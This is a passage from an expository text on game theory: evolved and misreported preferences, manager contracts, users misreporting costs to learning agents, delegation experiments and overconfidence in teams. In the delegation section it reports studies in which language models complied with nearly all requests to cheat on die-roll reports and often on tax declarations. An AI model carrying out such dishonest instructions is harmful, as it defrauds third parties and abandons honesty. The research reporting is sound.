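In the donation game, a player gains an extra 1 by defecting against a cooperator. If sophistication lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and lets the player deceive others half the time, its effective cost is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A deceiver among cooperators then earns 2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, more than the cooperators' 2, so deceivers invade. If deception works only a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1.2 and a deceiver earns 1.95, less than the cooperators. When the effective cost is too low, universal defection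 is not stable either, so the donation game has no stable population.

Heller and Mohlin's model exaggerates the power of deception, because victims never learn from experience to distrust a convincing story. But it also favors cooperation by assuming that players of equal sophistication always see each other's true preferences. Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on this assumption, which seems strong for highly skilled deceivers, since they would have good reason to conceal their preferences from each other too.

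### Choosing one's partners

In most of these models, players must accept whichever partner they meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, keep preferences hidden but allow similar players to meet more often than they would by chance. Evolution then favours a preference that combines a selfish part, the player's own payoff, with a moral part, the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. The stable weight on the moral part equals the degree to which like meets like. In the donation game, a player with this preference cooperates if that weight is above 1/3, the same threshold that rare altruists had to pass.

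Wang and Wu let the sorting depend on preferences. Players choose their partners and agree on how to play, possibly using a coin toss to decide who takes which role. The agreement must give neither partner a reason to break it. An outcome is stable if no two players would both rather leave their partners for each other.

When preferences are visible, partner choice protects the simple altruists that selfish partners exploited in the donation game. A player who values both payoffs equally perceives a total of 4 when cooperating with another altruist, but only 2 when exploited by a selfish player. Altruists therefore leave selfish partners for each other and earn 2 each, while selfish players are left with each other and earn 0. Wang and Wu note that partner choice has commonly promoted cooperation in experiments because it lets like-minded people associate.

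Such altruists do badly when the largest joint payoff comes with an unequal split. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, the players can reach the best total, 10, only if one gets 2 and the other gets 8. An altruist who cares only about the total is content to take the 2 every time. Purely selfish players get only 3 each in this game because they can't sustain the split that yields 10.

Two other preferences avoid both problems when everyone's type is visible. A *morally constrained selfish* player wants an efficient outcome first and the larger share of it second. A *parochial efficient* player cares about the pair's total payoff when its partner is of its own type, and values no outcome with any other partner. In the example, two players of either type can toss a coin for the better role and average 5 each. Wang and Wu prove that, in any game with finitely many actions, neither type earns less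 on average than a competing type, whatever their shares of the population.

Morally constrained and parochial players fare differently when preferences are hidden. Suppose efficient play gives one partner 4 and the other 2, and some morally constrained players get the 2. They would like to pair with each other and toss a coin for the better role, which would be worth 3 on average to each. But players of another type look the same and might accept the offer and then break the agreement, leaving the player who made it with only 1. If fewer than half of the players who look morally constrained really are, the offer is worth less than 2 on average, so a morally constrained player keeps its current match. A parochial player in the same position values its current match at nothing, so it has nothing to lose by making the offer. Wang and Wu prove that parochial efficient players still never earn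 less than a competing type.

This is an exception to the rule that hidden preferences favour selfish behaviour, but the preferences are partly revealed, because players in Wang and Wu's model see public labels. In a stable outcome, those labels must be consistent with whom people choose and how they play. In the donation game, a selfish player would break an agreement to cooperate, so selfish and parochial players can't share a label in any stable outcome. Wang and Wu characterise these outcomes but don't model how a population reaches them. They suggest that repeated changes of partner could gradually reveal who has which preferences, if others can observe the changes and what happens afterwards.

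## Managers and algorithms given a false objective

In 1985 the economists John Vickers and Chaim Fershtman each argued that an owner who wants profit may do best to reward a manager for something other than profit. The owner chooses what to reward and can write it into a contract that competitors may read. By contrast, people don't choose the preferences that evolution gives them, and others have to infer those preferences from signs such as a blush.

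### Rewarding a manager for sales

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed firms in which owners write contracts and managers then compete. The owners choose at the same time how much weight to put on profit and how much on revenue. The managers, who know everyone's contract, then maximise their own pay. If a contract puts weight *w* on profit and 1 − *w* on revenue, the manager maximises

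*w*(revenue − cost) + (1 − *w*)revenue = revenue − *w* × cost

A manager with *w* = 0.8 therefore makes the same choices as one who cares only about profit but believes that costs are 20% lower than they are. The contract has this effect even if the manager knows the true costs.

When firms compete by choosing quantities, owners in this model reward sales. A manager paid this way produces more than the profit-maximising quantity given rivals' current output, and the rivals respond by producing less. When firms sell similar but not identical products and compete on price, owners penalise sales instead. Sklivas (1987) found the same pattern. These contracts bring quantity competition closer to perfect competition, and price competition closer to collusion, than if managers maximised profit.

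### Reporting to a learning agent

Today the manager may be software. An advertiser who buys space on a platform typically enters a few key figures into a website, and the platform's software then bids in repeated auctions on the advertiser's behalf. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether such users should give the software true figures.

The software in their model minimises *regret*, the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by playing its single best action in every round. Each agent learns to play so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One common method gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have earned a lot, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. A regret-minimising agent doesn't reason about its opponents or try to punish or reward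 them.

The game between the users, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game, works as follows:

1. Each user has true parameters, such as a production cost, that determine the user's true payoffs.
2. Each user reports parameters, true or false, to their own agent.
3. The agents play the underlying game for many rounds. Each sees everyone's past actions and pursues the payoffs its user reported.
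4. Each user receives the average, over all rounds, of the true payoffs from what the agents did.

A user's only choice is what objective to report to their agent. The report changes how that agent plays, and the other agents adapt to the change. An honest report may therefore not be the user's best choice, even though each agent ends up playing about as well as it can against the others.

Kolumbus and Nisan mostly study games with only one *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no agent could gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. The average play of regret-minimising agents must approach that pattern in the long run, so the payoffs that users report to their agents determine the result, whichever regret-minimising algorithms the agents use.

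### Two users who both understate their costs

In their quantity-setting example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both users report the truth, each agent settles on producing 1/6. The price is 2/3 and each firm's profit is 1/36, or 0.0278.

An agent that has received a reported cost of *x*₁, and faces a rival producing *q*₂, increases its output *q*₁ until

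1 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ − *x*₁ = 0

Its user has something else to consider. For each extra unit the agent makes, the rival's agent eventually makes half a unit less, which raises the price by 1/2 on every unit the user sells. The user's true profit is therefore highest where

1 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ − 1/2 + *q*₁/2 = 0

The two conditions match when *x*₁ = 1/2 − *q*₁/2. The best report understates the true cost by half the quantity the firm produces.

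Against an honest rival, this gives a report of 3/8. The user's agent produces 1/4, the rival's agent cuts back from 1/6 to 1/8, and the user's profit rises to 0.0313. If the rival had stayed at 1/6, the extra production would have reduced the user's profit to 0.0208. The rival's profit falls from 0.0278 to 0.0156.

The rival's user can understate costs too. When both do what is best for them given the other's report, both report 2/5. Each agent then produces 1/5, the price falls to 3/5, and each firm's profit drops to 1/50. These are the row user's profits for the two reports:

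| | Other reports 1/2 | Other reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1/2 | 0.0278 | 0.0178 |
| Report 2/5 | 0.0311 | 0.0200 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. A manager's contract that puts 80% of the weight on profit and 20% on revenue produces the same outcome, because 0.8 × 1/2 = 2/5.

The example is also the externality game with *m* = 1/2 and *k* = −1. Understating cost by 1/10 is equivalent to overestimating the basic return *m* by 1/10, the same error that selection favoured in that game when players could misjudge their own return. Selection and owners' calculations produce the same distortion because both lead to the best point on the other player's best-reply line.

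When both firms understate their costs, customers gain 0.024 by the usual measure, the difference between what units are worth to them and what they pay, while the two firms together lose 0.016. With more firms, each has less influence on the others and so less reason to understate its cost. The same calculation with ten firms gives a reported cost of about 0.455, so each understates by 0.045 instead of 0.1.

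If one firm has much lower costs, misreporting can be profitable even when both users are free to do it. Suppose the firms' true costs are 0.3 and 0.6. With honest reports, both firms produce, and the lower-cost firm earns 0.111. If its user reports 0.2 instead, its agent produces 0.4 and the price is 0.6. That only covers the other firm's costs, so the lower-cost firm has the market to itself and earns 0.12. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that for two firms with constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve, misreporting never reduces total output in equilibrium. They also prove that if both firms stay in the market, neither gains from misreporting, and if one leaves, the other doesn't lose.

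### When misreporting helps both users

Kolumbus and Nisan also give an example in which false reports make both users better off than the truth would. The first user's agent chooses top or bottom and the second's chooses left or right. The first user's true payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is the first user's dominant choice. Against top, the second user gets 3 from left and 4 from right, so right is the better reply. Against bottom, left is better, though it gives the second user less than 4. When both users report honestly, the first agent learns to play bottom, the second learns to reply with left, and the first user gets 2.

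If the first user claims that top left is worth 5 instead of 1, the first agent no longer has a dominant choice. Whenever the second agent plays left often, the first agent moves towards top, and right then gives the second agent a higher payoff. Over many rounds, the first agent plays top half of the time and the second plays right three-quarters of the time. The first user's true average payoff rises from 2 to 3. As the claimed value grows, this average approaches 3.5.

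The second user can also gain by exaggerating. Raising the reported value of top left from 3 to just under 4 makes the second agent slower to abandon left when it faces top, so the first agent can play top more often. If the first user's claim is enormous and the second's is very close to 4, the agents play top right almost all the time, giving the first user about 3 and the second about 4. The second user's exaggeration lowers the first user's payoff by up to half a point, but both still do better than with honest reports. The users' game has no exact equilibrium here, though they can get as close as they like to a point where neither gains by changing the report.

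Their general result, Theorem 1, uses the *Stackelberg outcome*, which is what happens if one player moves first, visibly and irrevocably, and the other gives its best reply. The theorem applies to any two-player game with finitely many actions in which one player has a dominant choice. If the Stackelberg outcome with that player moving first differs from the equilibrium under honest reports, and users can report a wide enough range of payoffs, then honest reporting by everyone is not an equilibrium, because the player with the dominant choice gains by misreporting.

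In the proof, the user reports payoffs that make the desired first move look dominant. The user's agent soon plays only that move, and the other agent learns the best reply to it. A false report thus gives a user the advantage of moving first, even though the players move simultaneously.

The theorem doesn't help in the donation game, where the best first move is to defect. Two users could both report the payoffs of a guilt-prone player, but mutual defection would still be an equilibrium of the reported game. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any game with more than one coarse correlated equilibrium, the play of some regret-minimising agents never converges, even on average. The users therefore couldn't count on cooperation without knowing more about how their agents learn.

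When two players' interests are directly opposed, the effects of misreporting can cancel out. Kolumbus and Nisan consider a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. If both users report honestly, their average payoffs are 1/5 and 1/3. The first user could raise its average to 1/3 by misreporting alone. When both users choose their best reports, both reports are false, but the averages are again 1/5 and 1/3.

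Misreporting can also remove the reason for choosing a particular auction format. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a person bidding directly can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that users who bid through learning agents have reason to misreport that value to their agents. They also found that honest reporting is the dominant strategy in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid and people bidding directly usually bid less than the item is worth to them.

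### Why price competition reverses the result

The externality game with *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5 also describes two firms that set prices and have no production costs. Each firm sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus 0.5 times its rival's price. With honest reports, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444.

An agent with a reported cost of *x* raises its price *p*₁ until

1 − 2*p*₁ + 0.5*p*₂ + *x* = 0

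When the firm raises its price by 1, its rival raises its price by 1/4, which brings the firm 1/8 more customers. The user therefore wants the agent to act as if *x* were *p*₁/8. If both users choose *x* this way, both firms charge (1 + *x*)/1.5, so *x* = (1 + *x*)/12 and *x* = 1/11.

Each owner thus reports a fictional cost of 1/11, which matches the 9% overestimate of *m* that selection favoured. Both prices rise to 0.727 and both profits to 0.463, as with two optimists. The owners gain about a third of what they would gain from full collusion, while their customers pay 9% more per unit and buy less. Because production is free here, revenue equals profit, so an owner couldn't achieve this by changing the weights on them. The contract would have to charge the manager a fictional cost for each unit sold.

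In these examples, quantities are strategic substitutes and prices are strategic complements. A firm that sets quantities therefore gets a better response from its rival by looking aggressive, while one that sets prices does so by looking soft. An agent becomes aggressive when its costs are understated and soft when they are overstated. An algorithm that misestimates demand can also end up with higher prices, even if no owner planned it.

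If only one of the two price-setters misreports, its profit rises slightly, from 0.444 to 0.446, while its honest rival's rises to 0.460, so neither firm has reason to resist the other's distortion. In the quantity game, by contrast, the honest rival lost almost half its profit.

### Contracts that nobody else can see

In 1991 the economist Michael Katz objected that a manager's contract doesn't work as a commitment if it is secret. A rival can't respond to a contract it can't see, just as it can't respond to hidden preferences, so the owner does best to have the manager maximise profit.

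When the managers of the two quantity-setting firms act on a cost of 2/5, each firm produces 1/5 and earns 0.02. If one owner privately tells the manager to use the true cost of 1/2 while the rival still produces 1/5, the manager cuts output to 0.15 and the firm's profit rises to 0.0225. The other owner has the same incentive. A sensible rival expects this and ignores any distorted contract it can't verify, so each firm goes back to producing 1/6 and earning 1/36. A public contract has the same weakness if the owner and manager can renegotiate it in private.

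Secrecy therefore destroys the commitment, which may benefit the owners. When firms compete on quantity, secret contracts spare them the prisoner's dilemma, and customers face higher prices. When firms compete on price, the owners lose their extra profit and customers pay less. A rule that forces firms to publish managers' pay would help customers when firms compete on quantity and hurt them when firms compete on price.

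One reply to Katz is that some contracts are public and hard to fake. *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield, 2018) used a US rule that took effect in 2006 and 2007 and required public companies to describe in detail how they paid top executives. It sorted industries by whether competitors' actions were substitutes, as in quantity competition, or complements, as in price competition. Before the rule, about 15% of firms in the industries with substitutes tied their chief executive's pay to revenue. In the first year under the rule, roughly another 10% of firms in those industries did so for the first time. The share of new adopters was over 15% among firms with above-median market shares and under 7% among the rest. Industries with complements showed no such pattern.

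Rivals' behaviour also fitted the theory. Bloomfield used a firm's production costs to measure how aggressively it competed. These costs were about 5% higher after the firm adopted revenue-based pay, whether or not the contract was public. When rivals' reliance on revenue-based pay was one standard deviation higher, a firm's production costs were 2.6% lower, but only after the disclosure rule and only in the industries with substitutes.

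The figures for rivals are correlations, and sorting whole industries by how firms compete is difficult, as Bloomfield acknowledges. Firms may also have copied one another's pay packages once they could read them. But copying alone wouldn't explain why large firms changed most, or why the change occurred in only one type of industry. An earlier test, *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000), failed to confirm the theory's predictions about pay. This result is weaker evidence against the theory if, as Katz's argument implies, the predictions apply only where rivals can see and trust the contracts.

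In Kolumbus and Nisan's model of learning agents, no agent sees another user's report. The rival's agent adapts each round to what the user's agent does, so a distorted report works without anyone disclosing it.

Suppose a user has reported 3/8, and the honest rival's agent has settled on producing 1/8. If the user secretly switches to reporting the true cost, profit first rises from 0.0313 to 0.0352. But the rival's agent soon learns to produce more, and the user's profit gradually falls to 0.0278, so a patient user keeps the false report. Katz's objection still applies where a user can change the report faster than the other agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan rule this out by letting each user report only once.

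### What people do when they delegate

The users in these models know exactly how the other agents will respond, but real people usually don't, and they may care about more than money. Researchers have also trained delegated agents on rewards for helping others, but in the experiments here, ordinary participants choose the instructions.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, put people into groups of six and gave each person 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, every member put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%. If all six members give 2 per round, each is sure to keep 20. Someone who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps 4 on average.

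Some groups played for themselves. In others, each person chose one of five artificial agents before the game and couldn't intervene afterwards. Three of the agents each gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4). The fourth gave only when the others had given little in the previous round, and the fifth gave only when they had given enough. In a third version, participants set an agent's rules themselves. The target was reached by 8 of the 12 groups that played for themselves, 13 of the 15 that chose an agent and 7 of the 8 that programmed one.

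Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices. A person who has to choose a plan in advance can't abandon it in anger when somebody else gives nothing. The advantage comes from limiting how participants react to each other during the game. It differs from the advantage that a manager's contract gives an owner, since nobody saw anyone else's choice of agent before making their own.

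The numbers are small, and if delegation made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six. Payoffs were also more unequal with agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Of 16 groups that combined three people with three agents taken from successful groups, 11 succeeded, about the same rate as groups without agents.

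A larger follow-up suggests that the benefit of delegation is less general. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, studied 115 groups of four with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. At that risk, a player who contributes nothing in a group that misses the target ends up with 20 on average, the same as a player who contributes a fair share in a group that reaches it. Some participants programmed agents and others played for themselves, with either three or five possible contributions per round.

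With three options, groups that delegated contributed more but didn't succeed significantly more often. With five options, 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with only around half of those that delegated. People who played for themselves could watch the total and adjust as it neared the target. The agents followed rules their owners had set in advance, so some groups gave far more than they needed and others just missed the target.

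After the first game, the participants learned that they would play another with the same group, and those who had delegated could reprogram their agents. Members of delegating groups that had failed raised their contributions substantially. Groups that had played for themselves and failed gave less in the second game than those that had played for themselves and succeeded. Delegation seems to have made people more willing to keep trying, but also to have made it harder for them to hit the target exactly.

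People may treat a cooperative artificial agent worse than a cooperative person. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which participants cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans and were keen to exploit them. They warn that exploitation could become normal if rules required every AI system to be cooperative. The owner of such an agent would be in the same position as the simple altruist in the donation game.

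Delegation can also make the person giving the instructions less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 every time earned the most. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

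| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

These figures come from a study of 597 people. A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. A person who cheats by writing rules has to specify the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 2, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the lie to the program. The 15% figure partly reflects Köbis and colleagues' decision to count any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, but their main findings also held when they looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

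Nobody responds to the program in this task, so the participant gains no strategic advantage from its objective. The dial lets people choose an objective that leaves out the honesty most of them showed when reporting for themselves.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. But the machines were much more likely to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Many human agents reported honestly, even though they gave up money by refusing.

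Another experiment asked people to declare their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The language models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Human agents again complied much less often, and across the two tasks they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. A human agent has scruples, which may override an owner's dishonest objective. With these language models, the most effective substitute for scruples was an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, added at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well.

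## Team-mates who overestimate their own contribution

An owner who understates costs to a bidding or pricing agent knows the true figures, whereas overconfident people don't know they are wrong. Although they want only their own gain, they overestimate how good they are at the job and choose how hard to work based on that belief. This mistake about their own payoff can only make them worse off when they work alone, but it can make them better off in a team.

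### Working too hard beside someone who notices

Members of a team that shares its output tend to put in too little effort, because each bears the full burden of their own work but receives only part of what it produces. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this social dilemma in 1982. *The Positive Effects of Biased Self-Perceptions in Firms* (Gervais and Goldstein, 2007) examines what happens when a member of such a team overrates their own ability.

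*The role of self-confidence in teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto, 2024) describes the model and tests the theory in a laboratory. In the model, an extra hour of work adds more when the person doing it is more able, so someone who overrates their ability also overrates what that hour will add. It also adds more when the other team member works harder. One member is overconfident without knowing it, while the other has an accurate self-image and sees the colleague's bias. The overconfident member knows what the colleague thinks and disagrees. The overconfident member therefore works harder, and the colleague, expecting this, finds it worthwhile to work harder too.

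The externality game with *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5 models this situation if overconfidence means overestimating *m*, the basic return on effort. If one player overestimates it by 9% and the other is accurate, the overconfident player chooses an effort of 0.715 instead of 0.667. This would cut its payoff from 0.444 to 0.442 if its partner stayed at 0.667. But the partner raises its effort to 0.679, so the overconfident player ends up with 0.446 and the accurate partner gets 0.461.

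A larger error helps the partner more, but the overconfident player's own payoff peaks at an error of about 9%. Above about 18%, that player would be better off with an accurate estimate.

Gervais and Goldstein found that overconfidence can leave everyone better off even when the firm sets pay to maximise its own value, but that a leader's overconfidence can never benefit everyone. The externality game suggests why. If one player moves first and the other sees its effort, a leader who estimates *m* accurately already allows for the other's response. It puts in 0.714 and earns 0.446, the most that overconfidence could have brought it. A leader who overestimates *m* by 9% puts in 0.766 and falls back to 0.444.

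### Two distortions that look the same until the game changes

If both players overestimate *m* by 12.5%, each puts in 0.75 and earns 0.469. Two altruists with α = 1/3 put in the same effort and earn the same payoff, so, as in the donation game, an observer couldn't tell the two pairs apart. The table shows the same pairs when *k* changes to −0.5, so that each player's effort hurts the other.

| Both players | Effort, *k* = 0.5 | Payoff, *k* = 0.5 | Effort, *k* = −0.5 | Payoff, *k* = −0.5 |
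|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| Overestimate *m* by 12.5% | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.450 | 0.146 |
| Altruistic, α = 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.375 | 0.164 |

An altruist adds α*ky* to the return it sees on each unit of its own effort, where *y* is the other player's effort. With *k* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.75, this term is 0.125, the same amount by which the overconfident player overestimates *m*. When *k* is negative, the term is negative too, so the altruist reduces its effort. The overconfident player still adds 0.125, because its mistake doesn't depend on the other player. It works too hard in both games, which helps the other player when *k* is positive and hurts it when *k* is negative.

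With *k* = −0.5, selection on visible distortions would nevertheless remove this altruism and keep some of the overconfidence. An altruist with a selfish partner earns 0.157, less than the 0.160 it would earn by being selfish. If only one player overestimates *m* by 5%, that player earns slightly more than 0.160 and its partner earns 0.155.

Even with *k* = 0.5, selection would affect the two pairs differently. It would leave the altruists where they are but shrink the overconfident players' 12.5% error to the 9% that Heifetz and colleagues found. This is because working hard brings a smaller response from an overconfident partner, who raises its effort by only a quarter of a unit for each extra unit from the other player, while an altruist with α = 1/3 raises it by a third.

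Feedback can also undermine overconfidence. In the pair that earns 0.469 each, an overconfident player expects 0.563 and gets less than it expects every time, whereas an altruist predicts its own payoff correctly. How long the mistake lasts depends on whether the player can work out why it earned less.

### When the partner doesn't notice

Gervais and Goldstein's overconfident worker gains because a colleague sees the bias and responds. *On the Positive Effects of Overconfident Self-Perception in Teams* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) allows both members to be overconfident and varies what each knows about the other. It proves that overconfidence lowers a person's own payoff if the colleague is unaware of it. But two overconfident people who are unaware of each other's bias can each earn more than two people who see themselves accurately. This happens when their efforts reinforce each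 other strongly, or when the reinforcement is weak but the biases are moderate.

In the externality game with *k* = 0.5, suppose every player expects its partner to put in the ordinary 0.667, whatever the partner is really like. The row player's true payoffs are:

| | Other is accurate | Other overestimates *m* by 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.444 | 0.465 |
| Overestimates *m* by 12.5% | 0.441 | 0.463 |

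Hidden overconfidence works like a gift in the donation game: it lowers the overconfident person's own payoff by at most 0.004 and raises their partner's by about 0.02. A team of overconfident people does well, but any one of them would do slightly better with an accurate view of themselves, so selection works against hidden overconfidence for the same reason it works against hidden altruism.

Ludwig and colleagues also find that overconfident people are better off not knowing that a colleague is overconfident too. Suppose the colleague puts in 0.729, as in the bottom right of the table. The player's true best reply is 0.682. If the player expects the colleague to put in only 0.667, it puts in 0.729, which is already too much. If it learns what the colleague is really doing, it puts in 0.745 and its payoff falls from 0.463 to 0.462. Overconfidence makes the player put in too much, and underestimating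 the colleague partly offsets this, so correcting only the second error moves the player further from its best reply.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest this may be why many people seem not to notice overconfidence in others. But the comparison holds the colleague's effort fixed. If both players know about each other's bias and respond to it, each puts in effort of 0.75 and earns 0.469, so ignorance helps one person at a given moment but not the pair.

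### Mistakes about the other player

People misjudge each other as well as themselves. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study players who know their own payoffs exactly but have a distorted picture of what the other player is doing. Each player has a rule that turns the other's actual behaviour into believed behaviour. One rule might add 10% to whatever effort a partner makes, and another might assume the same effort whatever the partner does. A biased-belief equilibrium meets two conditions:

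1. Each player does what is best for it, given what it believes the other is doing.
2. Neither player could get a higher true payoff by having a different rule, given the other's rule.

The second condition accounts for the other player's response, so a false belief can survive because of what it leads the other player to do. In the main version of the concept, the rules must also preserve the direction of any change. A player may misjudge how much harder its partner is working, but may not think the partner is working less.

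Heller and Winter (2019) apply this to a partnership in an online appendix. Two people choose efforts between 0 and 1, and each earns the product of the two efforts minus a cost that rises with the square of their own. If the cost is the square of effort divided by 1.8, each partner's best reply is 90% of the other's effort. When both perceive their payoffs accurately, each wants to do a little less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to do nothing and earn nothing.

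Now suppose each partner believes that the other's effort is one-ninth higher than it really is, up to the maximum of 1. Each responds with 90 per cent of the inflated figure, which equals the other's actual effort, so the partners match each other. Both can put in 0.9, each thinking that the other puts in 1, and earn 0.36. Neither gains by doing less, because the other would then do less too, and neither could gain by switching to a different rule. These beliefs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because if both partners start at zero, they match each other and stay at zero.

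In this partnership, efforts are strategic complements. Heller and Winter prove that in games with complements where more action by one player benefits the other, players in a biased-belief equilibrium do at least as much as their best reply to the other's real behaviour, and never less than in the lowest ordinary Nash equilibrium. With substitutes, they do no more than their best reply, and they can't both do more than in every ordinary equilibrium. In both kinds of game, except at the limits of what players can choose, each player wishfully believes that the other treats it at least as well as the other really does. Pessimism appears in less common games where the actions are complements for one player and substitutes for the other.

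Wishful thinking can hurt both sides when two firms compete by setting quantities. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Firms with accurate beliefs each produce 1/3 and earn 0.111. If each instead produces 0.4 because it believes the other will produce only 0.2, the price drops to 0.2 and each earns 0.08. A firm with accurate beliefs can also lose out to a deluded rival. If the rival is convinced that the accurate firm will produce nothing, the rival produces 1/2, the accurate firm cuts its output to 1/4, and the rival earns 0.125, more than the 0.111 it would earn if both had accurate beliefs.

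In one example of price competition, by contrast, two firms at opposite ends of a street would ordinarily charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. If each wishfully believes that its rival charges 3, both can charge 2 and earn 1. Heller and Winter count this as a gain in social welfare, but they measure welfare by the firms' profits, and the customers pay twice as much.

Biased-belief equilibrium doesn't predict that distorted beliefs will prevail over accurate ones. Any ordinary Nash equilibrium is also the outcome of a biased-belief equilibrium in which each player is right about what the other does but would not notice if the other did something else. These players resemble the ones who committed to a fixed effort in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, and an opponent gains nothing from a visible distortion against either kind.

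### Wrong about the partner or wrong about oneself

In the externality game, wishful thinking about a partner can produce the same behaviour as overconfidence. With *k* = 0.5, a player who believes its partner puts in 1 rather than the actual 0.75 sees an extra return of 0.125 on its own effort, as if it had overestimated *m* by 12.5%. With *k* = −0.5, wishful thinking means believing the partner puts in less than it does. If each player puts in 0.45 and believes the other puts in 0.2, the extra return is again 0.125, and both earn 0.146, the same as the overconfident pair. Altruism still differs from overconfidence when *k* changes sign.

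A game in which the other player doesn't matter (*k* = 0) shows the difference between the two mistakes. The wishful thinker puts in the correct effort of 0.5 and earns 0.25, while the overconfident player puts in 0.563 and earns 0.246.

The same difference appears in any game with a dominant choice. Heller and Winter prove that no belief about the opponent can make a player cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but a false belief about the player's own payoff can, as it did in the donation game.

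Heller and Winter get round this limit by adding a third option, withdrawal, to the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 11 while the cooperator gets nothing. Withdrawal leaves both players with nothing. If each player believes the other is about to withdraw whenever the other is really about to cooperate, every choice seems to give the player nothing. The player may as well cooperate, and both can get 10. This cooperation is fragile because it depends on how players break a tie and on their mistaking a partner's cooperation for withdrawal.

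The two mistakes also need different corrections. A record of the partner's hours would correct the wishful thinker but not the overconfident player, while an accurate test of the player's own ability would do the reverse. If a team sees only its joint output, a disappointing result could mean that the partner worked less than the player believed or that the player is less able than they believed, so both mistakes may last. A firm that misjudges the demand for its product can have the same problem, since its sales also depend on its rivals' prices.

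### What people do in teams

Bruhin and colleagues designed their experiment to find out whether overconfidence raises effort directly, through the team-mate's response, or both. In 2019, they gave 240 people in Lausanne, mostly students, a general-knowledge quiz and ranked them in groups of twelve. A person's rank determined how much their work would be worth in a later task, but nobody learned their own rank. Half took an easy quiz, which tends to make people overrate themselves, and half took a hard one, which tends to make them underrate themselves. On average, people who took the easy quiz thought they ranked 1.2 places higher than they did, and people who took the hard quiz thought they ranked about half a place lower.

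The participants then spent eight rounds in fixed pairs, using a tray to catch balls that fell down a screen. Every click to move the tray cost them money. A catch was worth more if the person ranked higher or if their partner caught more, and the pair split the revenue equally. Each person saw their partner's true ability and the partner's own estimate of it, so they could tell whether their partner was overconfident.

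People who had taken the easy quiz clicked 24.4 times per round, 21% more than the others, who clicked 20.1 times. In separate sessions, Bruhin and colleagues told people their true ability before the task. The gap then fell to 8.5% and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that a good mood after an easy quiz was not the main cause of the larger gap.

People worked harder when their partner was more able, but a partner's overconfidence had no detectable effect on their effort, even in later rounds. Overconfidence in this experiment therefore looks more like the hidden kind, which benefits the partner, and people did earn more when their partner was more overconfident. Payoffs seemed to rise with a person's own overconfidence up to a moderate level and then fall, as the theory predicts, but this pattern was no longer significant once Bruhin and colleagues controlled for personal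 characteristics and the round of play.

The gains to the team were also modest. Pairs who had taken the easy quiz caught 4.8% more balls, brought in 6.4% more revenue and earned 4.0% more each, but each of these differences could be due to chance. The study compared people who overrated themselves with people who underrated themselves, so it doesn't show how much an overconfident team would gain over an accurate one.

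The lack of response may be partly because participants saw a number for their partner's bias but not the partner's clicks or catches. To respond, they had to reason that someone who overrates their ability will work harder. Colleagues who share an office can watch each other work, and might respond to the effort without having to work out its cause.

Overconfidence persisted through eight rounds of feedback. At the end, 113 of the 240 participants revised their estimate of their rank, but the average error in each group hardly changed. Each person's payoff depended on their partner's catches as well as their own ability, so participants could learn little about either from a poor round.

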